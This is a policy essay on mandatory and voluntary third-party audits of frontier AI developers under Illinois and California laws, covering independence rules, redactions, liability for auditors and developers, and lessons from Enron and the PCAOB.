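### The developer writes its own test

The auditor checks whether the company has complied with this part of the Act, including the requirement to follow its own framework. Suppose two companies test how much their models help untrained people complete one step in making a dangerous virus. The success rate is 10% without a model and 22% with either company's model.

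| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Promise in the framework | Delay release if the rise is above 5 points | Delay release if the rise is above 20 points |
| Measured rise | 12 points | 12 points |
| Decision | Releases the model | Releases the model |
| Likely audit finding | Material deviation | Substantial compliance |

The models are equally dangerous and both companies made the same decision, but only the company with the stricter promise gets a bad report. Developer A could avoid another bad report next year by raising its limit to 15 points, though it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

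An audit of whether a developer keeps its promises still has some value, because developers had published safety frameworks voluntarily for years and outsiders usually could not tell whether they followed them. But the audit cannot establish that a model is safe, and a developer that advertised it as proof of safety would be audit-washing.

The audit also leaves out some of the Act's other duties. Developers must report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours and must not punish whistleblowers, but those rules are in separate sections. An auditor has to check that the company has a process for handling incidents and follows it, but doesn't have to check that the company reported them to the state on time.

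### What the auditor reports and what the public can read

The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommended improvements;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority;
- the names of the people who did the audit and any conflicts of interest;
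- the methods used and the kind of information examined;
- the lead auditor's signature.

Readers will therefore learn roughly what the auditor saw, as Casper and colleagues recommended. The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, without redactions. It can require auditors to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying, which would make it hard for a second auditor to check the first one's work. The Act does not expressly mention interviews with staff or tests of the model, so an auditor who wants either may have to argue that it is necessary.

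Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with a short summary. The developer decides what to redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted version. The Act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps through a lawsuit.

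The Illinois Act lets developers impose confidentiality requirements and does not guarantee auditors the right to tell readers whether their conclusions depended on redacted material. METR had that right at Anthropic. The Act also sets no deadline for finishing the audit and, unlike the EU's Digital Services Act, does not require the company to respond to the auditor's recommendations.

A developer that skips the audit, fails to publish the report or breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Even the smallest company covered by the audit duty earns $1 million in about 18 hours. Only the Attorney General can sue for these fines. A bad audit is not itself a violation, but the Attorney General could use it as evidence that the company had broken its framework.

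Every covered company must send in a report, so the Illinois Attorney General won't have to rely on complaints the way New York City's enforcement agency does. Developers also pay the emergency management agency's costs of administering the Act.

### Accepted standards for a field that has few

The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants already use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean the rules for auditing accounts, and they have related standards for examining whether a client has complied with a contract or a law. An accounting firm could apply these related standards to a safety framework. They cover how to plan the work, gather evidence and write a report, but not how many attempts to break a model's safeguards are enough.

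The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that there is little agreement about the main risks. If a framework promises "rigorous testing" of whether a model helps with cyberattacks, one auditor might accept 200 automated attempts while another insists on several weeks of work by professional hackers, and both could say they had followed best practice.

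A careful accountant might refuse to give an opinion on such a vague promise, because an audit needs suitable criteria. Developers might then have to write promises that someone can check, which could be one of the law's more useful effects. But the developer chooses the auditor and could choose a less strict one.

The auditor must also have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. No exam or licence establishes that competence, and the state does not approve the auditors. If the Attorney General thought an auditor was unqualified, the state would probably have to argue in court that the developer had not had the audit the law requires, and a judge might then be the first official to decide what an AI auditor needs to know.

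Under the Act's independence rules, neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the audit's result. The Act does not specify whether a large consulting contract counts as a financial interest, or limit how many years in a row a company may keep the same auditor.

### California's two laws

California has tried to fill some of these gaps with two laws, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. These laws don't govern audits under the Illinois Act.

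| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Requires an audit | Requires auditors to register | Lets auditors apply for official recognition |
| Who must comply | Large frontier developers | Anyone selling audits of the controls that AI systems need to comply with California law | Only auditors that want recognition |
| Key date | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Registration from 1 January 2029 | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
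| Who receives the audit report | The developer, then the public and the state, with redactions | The audited company | The law does not require one |
| Main penalty | Fines for the developer | Removal from the register | Loss of recognition |

Under California's registration law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must give the state's Government Operations Agency a description of its services, methods and standards, along with any certifications it holds. The agency will publish this information and take reports of misconduct from the public. Auditors do not have to pass an exam, and the agency must state that registration is not an endorsement.

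The conduct rules are more demanding. Registered auditors may not examine their own work or take on an audit if a financial or personal connection would impair their judgement. A firm may not assign people who worked on the same subject for the audited company in the past 12 months. People working on an audit may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. This is a realistic concern, since one member of METR's team had received an offer from Anthropic. An earlier draft would have banned people from taking such a job for a year after the audit, but legislators removed that rule.

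They also removed a rule against disclosing confidential information, so confidentiality will depend mainly on contracts and, for accountants, on their professional code. Industry groups had wanted a duty of confidentiality to protect trade secrets. One possible advantage of the change is that auditors who discover something alarming and reveal it won't break this law, though they may still break their contract.

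Under AB 1405, an auditor must describe the limits of its work, including any gaps in the evidence or access it had. Such a description would have helped readers of the HireVue audit, but the bill only requires the auditor to give the report to the company. The auditor must also follow recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which allows more openly than the Illinois wording for the possibility that such standards may not exist.

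SB 813 covers a smaller group, the auditors that the agency will recognise as "independent verification organizations" under the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Applicants must show expertise in assessing AI risks, and they propose their own tests and methods. Companies don't have to hire a recognised auditor. If one does, the auditor may charge it a reasonable market rate, but the auditor must be independent of the company and its payment must not depend on the result.

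A July 2026 version of the bill would have created a seven-member commission to write two levels of standards, one for legal compliance and one for best practice. The state's Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have the expertise to judge AI in fields as different as healthcare and transport, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The final law replaces the commission with working groups that help the agency identify standards. California will therefore be able to recognise expert auditors, but it may still have no agreed level of safety for them to apply.

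### Virginia and Congress

Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists Virginia's HB 797 among the laws enacted by June. The law has the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science study the licensing of independent verification organisations. Studying the question first avoids writing weak rules in a hurry, but it will not produce any auditors before the Illinois audit duty begins.

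US Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The California Assembly committee's analysis describes several ways in which the draft is stronger than the Illinois law. A federal centre would license auditors and could suspend them. Large developers would have to use a licensed auditor twice a year and give it access to staff as well as unredacted documents. The auditor would also assess whether the developer's framework was adequate, so developer B could fail for setting its limit too high.

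MLex (2026) reported that Trahan helped to introduce a bipartisan bill in July. By early December Congress had not passed the proposed FRONTIER Act or any other law requiring such audits. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Audits in Illinois do not start until 2028, so she is more likely to be right about legislation than about finished reports.

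### Should an audit protect the developer in court?

California lawmakers spent more than a year on this question. The first version of SB 813, in March 2025, offered developers a large reward for voluntarily having their AI products certified by private bodies approved by the Attorney General. Certification would be an affirmative defence if a product later hurt someone or damaged property, so the defendant would win even if the injured person proved carelessness, unless the misconduct was intentional.

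The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a hypothetical company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, under the bill the family could recover nothing from either the company or the developer. The committee also warned that certifiers competing for clients would have a reason to lower their standards. Fathom, the organisation sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier itself.

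| Version of SB 813 | Effect of certification or an audit when someone sues |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeats the claim, unless the misconduct was intentional |
| Amendment agreed in April 2025 | The court presumes that the developer took due care, unless there is evidence against it |
| January 2026 | No special protection |
| Signed in September 2026 | Relevant to the case but does not decide it |

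The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to the April change in response to the committee's concerns. It would have protected only developers and had less effect than it might seem, because someone who sues for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway. By January 2026, the provisions listed in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) included no protection. The trade group TechNet then complained that the system "lacks clear incentives" for companies to take part.

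TechNet was right that a developer has less reason to pay for a voluntary audit if the result can't help it in court and may hurt it. But complete protection creates a worse problem, because it removes the developer's financial reason to prevent harm. Suppose a developer faces a 1% chance of causing $500 million in harm, an expected cost of $5 million. A $1 million safeguard that halves the chance would save $2.5 million on average, so the developer buys it. If a certificate removes all liability, the safeguard saves the developer nothing. The developer will buy the certificate and skip the safeguard unless the certifier insists on it, and the victims will bear the loss.

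The final wording seems about right for now. A judge or jury can give a thorough audit some weight and ignore a superficial one. The Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of trial lawyers, said courts could already do this. Stronger protection might become reasonable for particular risks once there is a settled test. For example, a developer that passed a recognised test for dangerous medical advice could deserve some credit if such advice harmed a patient, but an audit of its defences against cyberattacks should not affect that patient's claim.

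The Illinois Act does not let people sue a developer for breaking it, but it gives developers no protection from claims under other laws. Someone injured by a model could therefore use a published audit report as evidence in an ordinary negligence claim, which gives the developer's lawyers a reason to prefer mild wording and extensive redactions. But the developer cannot easily avoid publication by deciding that the law doesn't apply, as an employer in New York City can.

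### Whom does a careless auditor answer to?

The Illinois Act sets no penalty for auditors. A developer could sue its auditor for breach of contract, but a developer that received an undeserved good report has no reason to. California can remove a careless auditor from its register and refer the case to the Attorney General or another authority. If the auditor is a licensed accountant, the state's Board of Accountancy investigates instead. None of these measures compensates anyone who was hurt.

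American courts faced a similar problem in *Ultramares v. Touche*, decided in New York in 1931. The accounting firm Touche, Niven & Co. had approved the accounts of a rubber importer and supplied 32 signed copies, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders. The accounts showed a healthy company, but the importer was insolvent. Ultramares, which had lent it money, sued the accountants.

Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the lender could not recover for negligence because it was not the accountants' client. He reasoned that otherwise a single mistake could expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The accountants could still be liable for fraud, which might include approving accounts they had no real basis for believing. Many states later allowed somewhat wider claims. Illinois protects licensed accountants against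 most negligence claims by outsiders, unless the accountant knew that the client mainly intended the work to benefit or influence the person suing.

The concern about unlimited liability is even stronger for frontier AI, where one incident could harm millions of people. But *Ultramares* was about a lender that lost money after relying on a report. Someone injured in a cyberattack on a hospital has probably never heard of the audit, and could not have protected themselves by reading it.

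Courts have sometimes been more willing to hold certifiers responsible for physical injuries. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California woman slipped in shoes that carried Good Housekeeping magazine's seal of approval. An appeal court allowed her to sue the magazine's publisher for negligently endorsing the shoes, although she had bought them from someone else. She had relied on the seal, so the case only partly helps a person who knew nothing of an audit. European courts have similarly disagreed about whether the company that certified PIP's breast implants was responsible for the harm they caused.

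Full liability might leave no firms willing to audit. If an audit brings in a fee of $2 million and carries a 0.5% chance of a $1 billion claim, the expected cost is $5 million, so a sensible firm would turn the work down. If the law capped the auditor's liability at $40 million, the expected cost would fall to $200,000, and the firm could insure against the claim. The auditor would still have reason to be careful. Victims could claim the rest of their losses from the developer, which is another reason not to let the audit shield the developer from liability too.

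A cap on auditors' liability should not cover an auditor that lies or knowingly ignores evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbor for auditors with a similar limit, but it depends on best practice, which a court would currently have trouble defining.

### Arthur Andersen and the regulator that followed

According to the California Legislature's analysis of *AB 1405*, the bill's author compared AI audits to financial audits, which improve transparency and reduce risk in capital markets. Financial auditing has also had some serious failures, and financial auditors in the United States once largely supervised themselves.

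Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts, and Andersen's staff had destroyed documents about Enron. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty, but by then the firm had lost its clients and nearly all its staff.

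Enron provided well under 1% of Andersen's income, which was more than $9 billion a year. Andersen's size and reputation did not prevent the failure, perhaps because the partners who dealt with Enron depended on it much more than the firm as a whole did. A small AI evaluator could depend on a single developer for most of its income or access.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB. The board registers audit firms, writes standards, inspects audits and punishes firms. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years, with public companies paying most of the cost. The same law barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors.

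California registers auditors, as the PCAOB does, but does not routinely inspect them. The state's agency may investigate reported violations, but outsiders who can't see an audit report are unlikely to notice any. Illinois has no equivalent body. Both states could easily adopt the rule on independent directors. These directors still owe loyalty to the company, but they have less to lose from an unfavorable report than the managers whose work is audited.

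The comparison with accounting has limits, however:

- **Accountants already had detailed rules.** The PCAOB could check whether auditors had applied them properly. An AI board would have to supervise auditors while experts were still arguing about what a safe model is.
- **Bad accounts tend to come to light.** A company that invents profits eventually runs out of cash. If careless audits leave a 1% chance of disaster each year, there is still about a 90% chance that nothing happens for ten years, and the auditor will look competent throughout.
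- **Investors have the money and motive to complain.** They can sue or sell their shares. Most people at risk from a frontier model have no connection with the company that made it.
- **There may be very few AI auditors.** Andersen's collapse reduced the five largest accounting firms to four. If only three firms could audit frontier developers, a regulator would hesitate to ban one.

The second difference makes inspections more important for AI than for accounting. If nobody can wait for failures to reveal bad auditors, someone has to repeat a sample of audits, as engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

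### Finding enough auditors

Large technology trade groups told California legislators that the AI auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked agreed procedures, rules for auditors' conduct, and enough resources for complex work. The groups were opposing an earlier version of AB 1405, but Brundage and colleagues also found that even the best AI assessments lacked features standard in established audit industries.

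The Assembly committee lists several California bills that originally required an audit but lost that requirement, including SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI. As of July 2026, California had enacted no requirement for an independent AI audit. Lawmakers hesitate to require audits because there are few auditors, and the lack of legal requirements in turn makes firms hesitate to train more. Illinois has interrupted this cycle by giving firms 18 months' notice that there will be a market for audits.

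That market will be small, but the audits will take a lot of work. METR spent about half a year of one person's time on one question at Anthropic. If each of the framework's ten topics took as long and eight companies qualified, the audits would need 40 person-years of work every year. This estimate is probably too high, because checking a written promise should usually be quicker than estimating how fast research is moving. Still, few independent organisations could spare even ten people who understand frontier models.

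Developers also compete for the same people. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with more than a dozen contributors, concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI. One of its writers has since moved to Anthropic, and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

Accounting firms have auditing staff and experience, while evaluators such as METR know the models. The Illinois Act lets an auditor hire outside experts, so partnerships between the two seem likely. California accepts accountants' existing professional rules in place of several of its own. This avoids duplication, but it may also give large accounting firms an early advantage. Some of these firms left the hardest questions unanswered when they audited platforms in Europe.

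Several organisations already offer credentials. ISACA, an association of information technology auditors, has one in AI audit for people who already hold an auditing qualification. The privacy association IAPP certifies people in AI governance, a broader subject. ForHumanity and BABL AI train auditors in their own methods. Buyers can't easily compare these credentials, and California's register will list an auditor's certifications without ranking them.

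*Going pro?*, a 2025 study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, examines whether AI assurance should become a profession. Besides an exam, a profession needs an agreed body of knowledge, a duty to people other than the client, and a licence that members can lose. An exam written today would probably test the skills that are easiest to standardise, such as checking whether a company keeps proper records. It might exclude someone who is very good at breaking a model's safeguards but has never worked in an audit firm.

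It would make more sense to accredit organisations first, for particular kinds of work such as testing whether an AI system can help with cyberattacks, and to re-check some of their results. A licence for individuals could follow once there was evidence about which skills lead to better audits. Journalists and researchers who test products from outside should not need a licence, because they don't ask the public to rely on an official certificate. AB 1405 is mostly consistent with this distinction, since it covers audits done on behalf of someone else to assess controls required by state law.

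### Cost, overlapping laws and box-ticking

The cost to developers is the weakest objection to the Illinois law. A $5 million audit would cost the smallest company the law covers 1% of its revenue, and the largest a much smaller share. The cost to auditors of California's register is a more serious concern. The California Legislature's *AB 1405* estimated that the register in a 2025 draft would cost $5–10 million a year. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the lower figure, each would pay $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a university group or small non-profit might decide not to register. California could avoid this by charging audited companies instead, as the PCAOB does.

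Companies also object that each state will have its own rules. TechNet pointed to separate proposals in Ohio and Connecticut and warned that their "best practices" might conflict. This is less of a problem for frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as similar enough to form a national standard in practice. The Illinois Act also lets a company comply by following a state-approved federal law or guidance document whose audit requirements are at least roughly as strict as the Act's. The voluntary White House accord would not qualify in its present form. California's SB 813 requires the agency to accept existing audits where they meet its requirements.

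Overlapping state rules could become a problem if states define compliance differently or if each requires its own auditor. But if Congress set a single national rule that required only a weak audit and stopped states from requiring more, there would be no better state audit to compare it with.

The objection about box-ticking is harder to answer. A company could hold every required meeting, fill in every form and still release a dangerous model. Auditors can reduce this risk by testing whether procedures work. Suppose a framework says that any employee can halt a release by raising a safety concern. An auditor could check that a form for raising concerns exists, or could trace the last 20 concerns to find out how many delayed a release and who overruled the rest. The Illinois Act requires auditors to assess whether senior staff have real authority, which gives them a reason to use the second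 method but does not oblige them to.

Even the second method leaves the developer's own limits in place. Anthropic has proposed that evaluators publish their view of a company's risk report, including whether they disagree with its estimate of the danger and whether its redactions were appropriate. It has also suggested public or pooled funding, so that evaluators don't depend on one developer. If a state adopted both ideas, an evaluator whom developer B had not paid would give an opinion on whether developer B's limit was sensible.
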